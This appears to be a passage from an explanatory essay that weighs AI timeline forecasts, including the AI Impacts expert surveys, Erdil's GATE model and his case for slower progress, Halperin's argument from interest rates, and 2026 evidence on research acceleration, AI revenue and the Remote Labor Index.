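### Objections to the survey

Cotra told Docker in 2022 that researchers' answers to such surveys were inconsistent and hasty. The 2023 results support both criticisms. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, and the questionnaire took about 15 minutes.

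Grace largely concedes the point. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published in October 2025, lists inconsistency first among the survey's serious weaknesses. She keeps asking the same question in several ways so that readers can see how the wording affects the answers. Grace and colleagues add that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even if most of the guesses are poor. This works when people's errors differ and cancel out, but if a question's wording skews everyone's answers the same way, the error stays in the average however many people answer.

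Another worry is that the 85% who didn't reply would have answered differently. A commenter called lilly, writing under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), suspected that researchers with little concern about AI's risks had never opened the questionnaire. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. An analysis of other surveys suggests a response rate of around 10% for a survey sent to so many people, so 15% is respectable.

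Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who didn't, and researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others, so a more representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. These data can't show whether people with particular opinions were less likely to reply, but only a small share of respondents had thought a great deal about the subject, which makes it unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the sample.

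The paper itself raises the objection that knowing about AI is different from knowing how to forecast, and it cites evidence that experts often predict their own subjects badly. Grace answers that guessing is unavoidable, since any decision to hurry or regulate a technology already relies on a guess about its future. Where no trustworthy model exists, she prefers the guesses of many informed people to the unstated guess of one official. She wants readers to treat the numbers as rough estimates.

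Recent experience gives the researchers some support. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, which suggests that knowing the field helped more than skill at forecasting.

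### The forecasts against events

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced AI labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

Respondents expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, or to fine-tune a language model without help, by 2028. Both forecasts look about right or a little too late, because these jobs are probably similar in size to the 12-hour software tasks that the best AI could complete in half of its attempts by March 2026.

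One mathematics task was to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, given a list of such problems and no further human input. Respondents expected AI to do this about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. The paper's chart, which appears to run from the earliest milestone to the latest, places the task after HLMI, and so after 2047. The Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, was proved with AI in November 2026. Whether this meets the exact wording of the task depends on how much people contributed, but the wording can't explain a gap of two decades.

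Forecasters were still divided two years after the survey. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts on a 2025 panel gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%.

Respondents in 2023 were similarly doubtful that AI would routinely find and prove theorems good enough for top journals. They also placed this about 20 years after the novel. By 2026, AI had raised career questions for young mathematicians. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed graduate students and postdocs on the grounds that early-career researchers have the most at stake. They asked about the job market and AI's effect on respondents' own research.

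Quick feedback, which Cotra expected to favour programming, may explain part of the error. A computer can check a formal proof much as tests check code, but no quick test shows whether a novel will sell.

The forecasts for AI research also look too late. Respondents placed both replicating a machine-learning paper and producing a new one more than ten years away, and in the chart, full automation of the AI researcher's job comes later than HLMI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. All of the update's forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is only a forecast, but a doubling of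 the pace would be surprising if full automation of the job were still more than 20 years away.

AI researchers' forecasts are not always too late. For several years researchers pushed their forecasts back, and by 2023 they had given later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that respondents had dated in 2016. No fixed correction would have worked in both periods. The main forecast for HLMI is still unresolved, and its 10% date is not until next year.

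### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts has since surveyed another 1,580 researchers who had published at top AI venues, using almost the same questions as in earlier rounds. Its front page featured the results in August 2026, but the survey dates from 2024 and so predates much of the progress described above. The headline describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which implies that the forecast dates have moved earlier again, but the front page doesn't give the new dates. AI Impacts also calls the survey the largest of its time, which can't be right because the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

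The smaller sample may make non-response a bigger problem. In the FAQ, Grace mentions tens of thousands of people who didn't take part in 2024. If there were at least 20,000 of them, the response rate was no more than about 7%, half the 2023 rate.

### Grace's interview

The page for Grace's episode has a short description and a list of chapters, but no transcript. The same is true of the page for her other interview about the survey, Cognitive Revolution's *Surveying 2,700+ AI Researchers on the Industry's Future*. Anyone who wants the forecasts in writing has to read the paper.

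Docker and Grace spent the first 18 minutes on the surveys, according to the chapter times. The Future of Life Institute page doesn't specify which event the researchers were forecasting, though the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation are 69 years apart. One chapter title mentions "the human-level intelligence threshold", which could refer to either. The page also omits the dates, their ranges, and the assumption that science continues undisrupted.

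This episode's page makes it easier than Davidson's to check whether the forecast has changed, because its description links to AI Impacts. Adamczewski's reanalysis and the 2024 survey have both appeared there since the interview. The episode's title is now out of date, since Grace says in the FAQ that a survey published in 2025 was 53% larger.

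## The case for slower change, and the evidence on each side

Few of the AI researchers whom Grace surveyed had thought much about when machines would do all human work. Ege Erdil, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, studied the question for a living, and he still expected that to take decades when he spoke to Docker in the Future of Life Institute's *How Close Are We to AGI?*, released on 28 March 2025.

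### GATE's dates and Erdil's

The interview starts with GATE, a model of AI and automation that Epoch had just published. GATE uses the link from Davidson's model between effective compute and the share of tasks AI can do. Erdil's biggest complaint about Davidson's model was that investment followed fixed rules, which could give very unreasonable results with extreme inputs.

*Techno prophets try macroeconomics* describes GATE as a model in which one imaginary person makes all the major saving and investment decisions for the whole economy. As in most economic models, that person chooses the plan with the best outcome over time. This makes it possible to study how doubt about AI affects investment. An investor who sees only a 10% chance that AI will ever do everything may still be right to invest a lot early, because the first results show whether automation is on course for 100%.

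With the default settings, including a training requirement of about 10^36 FLOP, GATE reaches full automation in 10 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2040. Large economic effects begin within three or four years. Erdil warned Docker against overselling these dates, because he doesn't regard GATE as a predictive model. He uses it to catch inconsistent beliefs. For example, someone may hold moderate-sounding views on chips, software and investment without noticing how early a date those views imply together.

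GATE leaves out general scientific research by AI, which the heads of AI companies tend to emphasise. The growth it projects comes mostly from extra AI workers. Labour earns 60 to 65% of the world's income, and companies can't reinvest profits in making more people, but they could reinvest them in making more AIs. A shortage of chips would limit this at first. Erdil estimated that one H100, a leading AI chip at the time, computes about as much as a human brain, and that the world had perhaps 10 million of them, compared with billions of people.

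Erdil's own dates were later than GATE's. He told Docker that progress would probably slow at the end of the decade and that full automation might come ten years after that or later, but he never gave a median. Three weeks later, the description of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, listed his timeline and that of his colleague Tamay Besiroglu as "2045+". By then the two were launching Mechanize, which Patel introduced as a company dedicated to automating all work, so Erdil's doubts were only about how soon full automation would come.

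### Why he expected a slowdown

Estimates for language models suggest that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year. Erdil doubts this is a law of nature. Over 35 years, a threefold annual gain multiplies to about 10^17, so if AGI needs 10^36 FLOP with today's algorithms, it would have needed about 10^53 with 1990 algorithms. Erdil thinks a requirement far above 10^40 is implausible, given how much computation evolution used to produce the brain. The fast progress must therefore be recent, and it began at about the time developers started using far more computation. He suspects the added computation caused it by letting developers run more experiments.

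If so, automating AI research may gain little by itself. Researchers and experiments complement each other, and if a company had a thousand times as many researchers but the same chips, the researchers would soon face long waits to use them. Erdil also doubted that AI could take over AI research without being able to do most other remote work.

He also worried about the threefold figure because chess programs had improved steadily in the 1990s without bringing AGI closer. When Docker pressed him, he granted that language models are much more general, but he still didn't know whether progress on them translates into progress towards AGI at the same rate.

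The reason for the slowdown is that spending on chips can't keep growing at its recent pace past about 2030 unless AI has begun to enlarge the whole economy. OpenAI was forecasting revenue of $100 billion a year by 2029, and Erdil thought that was nowhere near enough.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, has an argument against short timelines that doesn't depend on any view about chips or algorithms. He explained it in the September 2025 Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. The argument comes from *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, his paper with Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish, which the show notes link to.

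People have little reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. If enough people expected either outcome, lenders would become scarce and the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) would rise. Halperin prefers this rate to share prices as an indicator because it would rise in both cases. Share prices might rise with a good outcome, but extinction would wipe them out.

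Economists have a standard formula for the link between growth and the real rate:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth in people's consumption, and ρ is their impatience, the return they would want even if they expected no growth. θ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. At θ = 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of the next dollar. The table uses ρ = 1% and θ = 1 for a 30-year loan.

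| What lenders expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 3% |
| 30% growth for certain | 31% |
| An even chance of each | about 5.3% |
| A 20% chance of 30% growth, otherwise 2% | about 3.7% |

Uncertainty greatly weakens the signal. After 30 years of explosive growth, lenders would be thousands of times richer and would hardly notice the repayment, so they value a 30-year bond almost entirely for what it would be worth to them if growth stayed ordinary. An even chance of explosive growth roughly halves what they will pay for the bond, which adds only about 2.3 percentage points to its annual interest rate. A 50% chance of extinction within those 30 years would have much the same effect.

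Around 2020 and 2021, long-term real rates in the US were about −1 to −1.5%. Halperin said they had since risen by two to three points, mostly because central banks were fighting inflation. At around 2%, they were still below the 3% that the formula gives for ordinary growth, so the formula is a better guide to large changes in rates than to their levels. Rates this low show that bond traders were nowhere near certain of explosive growth, though traders may still have thought it possible. A 20% chance adds only about 0.7 points, which is hard to separate from the effects of monetary policy. Anyone can repeat the test, because the US Treasury publishes the yield on its 30-year inflation-linked bonds every working day.

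The main reply is that the markets may be wrong, and Halperin partly agrees. Betting against a mistaken price takes patience and capital when the payoff is decades away. He compared the problem to betting on a presidential election four years early, when the odds on hopeless candidates stay too high because few traders want to tie up their money. He called himself "substantially more bullish" on transformative AI than the markets, and he had moved at least half his research from monetary policy to AI. He finds the market argument most useful against very short timelines, such as the one in *AI 2027*, because markets tend to be more efficient over a few years than over thirty.

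Erdil raised another objection in his own interview. People have a reason to save more if money may later buy things that nobody can buy now, such as a cure for ageing. Halperin ranks this among the two or three best objections. He answers that faster growth has gone with higher real interest rates across 60 countries, and that people whose incomes grew by 30% a year could afford the cure anyway. The historical part of this answer is weak because no country has sustained growth close to 30%, and even China managed only about 10% for three decades.

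Fear of losing one's job to AI also encourages saving. Erdil advised Docker's listeners to save and invest more in case the transformation comes. If many people took that advice, their extra saving would hold down the interest rates that Halperin watches.

### Wildeford on method

In April 2026, Docker discussed forecasting methods with Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology*, Wildeford argues that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology. "Normal technology" refers to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet and treats it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies.

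The topics include benchmark trends, delays in adoption and effects on productivity, and most of the evidence bearing on the disagreement between Davidson and Erdil concerns these topics. The interview has an 11-minute chapter on forecasting methodology and another on forecasting with AI, including when AI may surpass human forecasters. AI is close to doing so. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) describes a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots.

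### Can research speed up without more computation?

Davidson and Kokotajlo think that it can, while Erdil expects AI researchers to run out of computation for experiments.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth of AI's capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. This is evidence against the view that each advance needs a much larger training run. It is weaker evidence against Erdil's argument, because a company can run a huge number of experiments before training a model of modest size. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

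AI is doing more of the research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If leading the work meant fully automating it, Davidson's formula for partial automation would give a speed-up of between 1.35 and about 2.5 times. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled falls within that range.

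Measurements of how much AI helps programmers vary more widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR considered this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April, the average answer was four times.

The past year's evidence favours Davidson and Kokotajlo, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding AI researchers, which their argument depends on. AI companies were also adding chips, so some of the acceleration may have come from the extra experiments those chips allowed. A year in which a leading company had many more AI researchers but no more chips would be a much better test. If progress kept accelerating, Erdil's main objection would fail.

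### Does partial automation earn enough to pay for more?

In both Davidson's model and GATE, the output that AI adds helps to pay for more chips and research. So far that added output is small. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026 and had barely moved in two months, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* in Fortune. Erdil thought $100 billion was far too low a figure for 2029, and OpenAI reached half of that three years early. But $50 billion is 0.5% of the $10 trillion a year that AI could add at the start of Davidson's takeoff, although customers presumably gain more than they pay and OpenAI is only one company.

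AI also doesn't cover its costs. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, which means OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in the stock market. Most of the money spent on the centres goes on imports. These GDP gains come from spending on AI, whereas the feedback loop depends on gains from using it. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

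Investors are therefore paying for growth in advance, much as GATE's imaginary investor might, but their spending can't grow exponentially for long. Halperin told Docker in 2025 that the largest technology companies' capital spending was about 1% of US GDP. If it tripled every year, to take an illustrative rate, it would exceed US GDP within five years.

Erdil has the stronger case so far. He would lose the argument if AI revenue kept pace with spending on chips until 2030 and productivity clearly rose. But the dispute matters less if research can accelerate on existing chips, as Kokotajlo expects.

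### Does skill on tests carry over to paid work?

Docker asked Halperin how a chatbot could be better than he was at mathematics and programming yet have so little effect on the economy. Halperin called it "one of the greatest questions of our time" and offered several explanations. New technology spreads slowly, and companies often have to reorganise before they benefit from it. In a Microsoft experiment, workers who received an AI assistant spent much less time on email but just as much in meetings. Benchmarks may also reward tasks whose answers are easy to check, while most jobs include a lot of other work.

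The Remote Labor Index tests the last explanation by giving AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to do. It measures how often the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

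Such a large change in 13 months makes it hard to argue that AI's abilities stay confined to exams. It also fits Erdil's prediction to Docker that AI would first automate self-contained work that a company can hand to a contractor for two days. He expected jobs that depend on months of familiarity with a company to be automated later, along with skilled physical work, because evolution has had so long to perfect how the human body handles objects. Freelance projects are the kind of work he expected to be automated first, so a score of 41.3% implies less about ordinary employment than it first appears to.

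Patel (2026) makes a similar point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, although he expects superintelligence by 2030. He argues that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity at work. An employee six months into a job knows a great deal that nobody wrote down.

To settle the question, Halperin has suggested that the US government pay for regular tests of AI on its list of about 19,000 tasks that American workers do. The tests would measure how many of the tasks AI can perform alone and how much it helps people with the rest. The list would need frequent updates as jobs changed. A cheaper test would be to give an AI one ordinary job for six months and see whether its employer wanted to keep it.

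### Erdil in November 2026

Patel (2026) brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation, at least five years earlier than his median in April 2025. He gave a 10 to 20% chance that within three years AI research will accelerate itself with a fixed pool of chips, making perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel found that they agreed on much more than he had expected, including that the world needs a serious plan at either probability.

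Erdil now expects much faster progress than he did in 2025. He forecasts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, and robots will be able to do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. In 2025 he told Docker that a sudden breakthrough in robotics would be a big reason to shorten his timeline, but that he didn't expect one by the end of 2030. Robots that fold laundry may not count as such a breakthrough, but they would be much closer to one than he used to expect.

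### Dates, ranges and conditions in the interviews

When Erdil said that GATE's defaults gave "timelines of 10 or 15 years", Docker asked what the timelines were to. Erdil said they were to the automation of every task that would otherwise hold back GDP. His personal forecast was never as clear. In the last question, Docker suggested that Erdil's "median scenario" might be increased automation over the next 20 years. Erdil neither accepted nor corrected this, and he gave no range. A listener could easily have mistaken a median of 2045, or GATE's much earlier dates, for Erdil's own forecast.

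Docker asked Erdil what would convince him that AGI was coming by 2030, or not until 2100. For the early date, Erdil wanted to see clear trends in long-term planning, the handling of long documents and physical skill. For the late date, he wanted to see five or ten years in which adding computation basically didn't work.

Halperin defined the event precisely, as either 30% annual growth or human extinction within about 30 years. He gave no date or probability of his own, even after saying he disagreed with the markets, and Docker didn't ask for one. They spent much of the conversation on the conditions for his argument. Docker raised the strongest objections and asked how anyone would know that AI had caused a rise in interest rates. Halperin admitted there was no definitive way to tell.

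The page for Wildeford's episode lists a chapter called "AGI policy timelines" but gives no date or range for AGI and doesn't define it. The Future of Life Institute's page for Erdil's episode lists "what could change Ege's current AI timelines" as a topic but doesn't give those timelines or mention his later move to 2040. The podcast hosting service Zencastr has automatic transcripts of the Erdil and Halperin interviews. They are useful, but Erdil's contains errors. It renders Ajeya Cotra's name as "H.A.I.C.O.T.R.A." and has "TensorFlow" where Erdil seems to be giving a number for the computation done by evolution.
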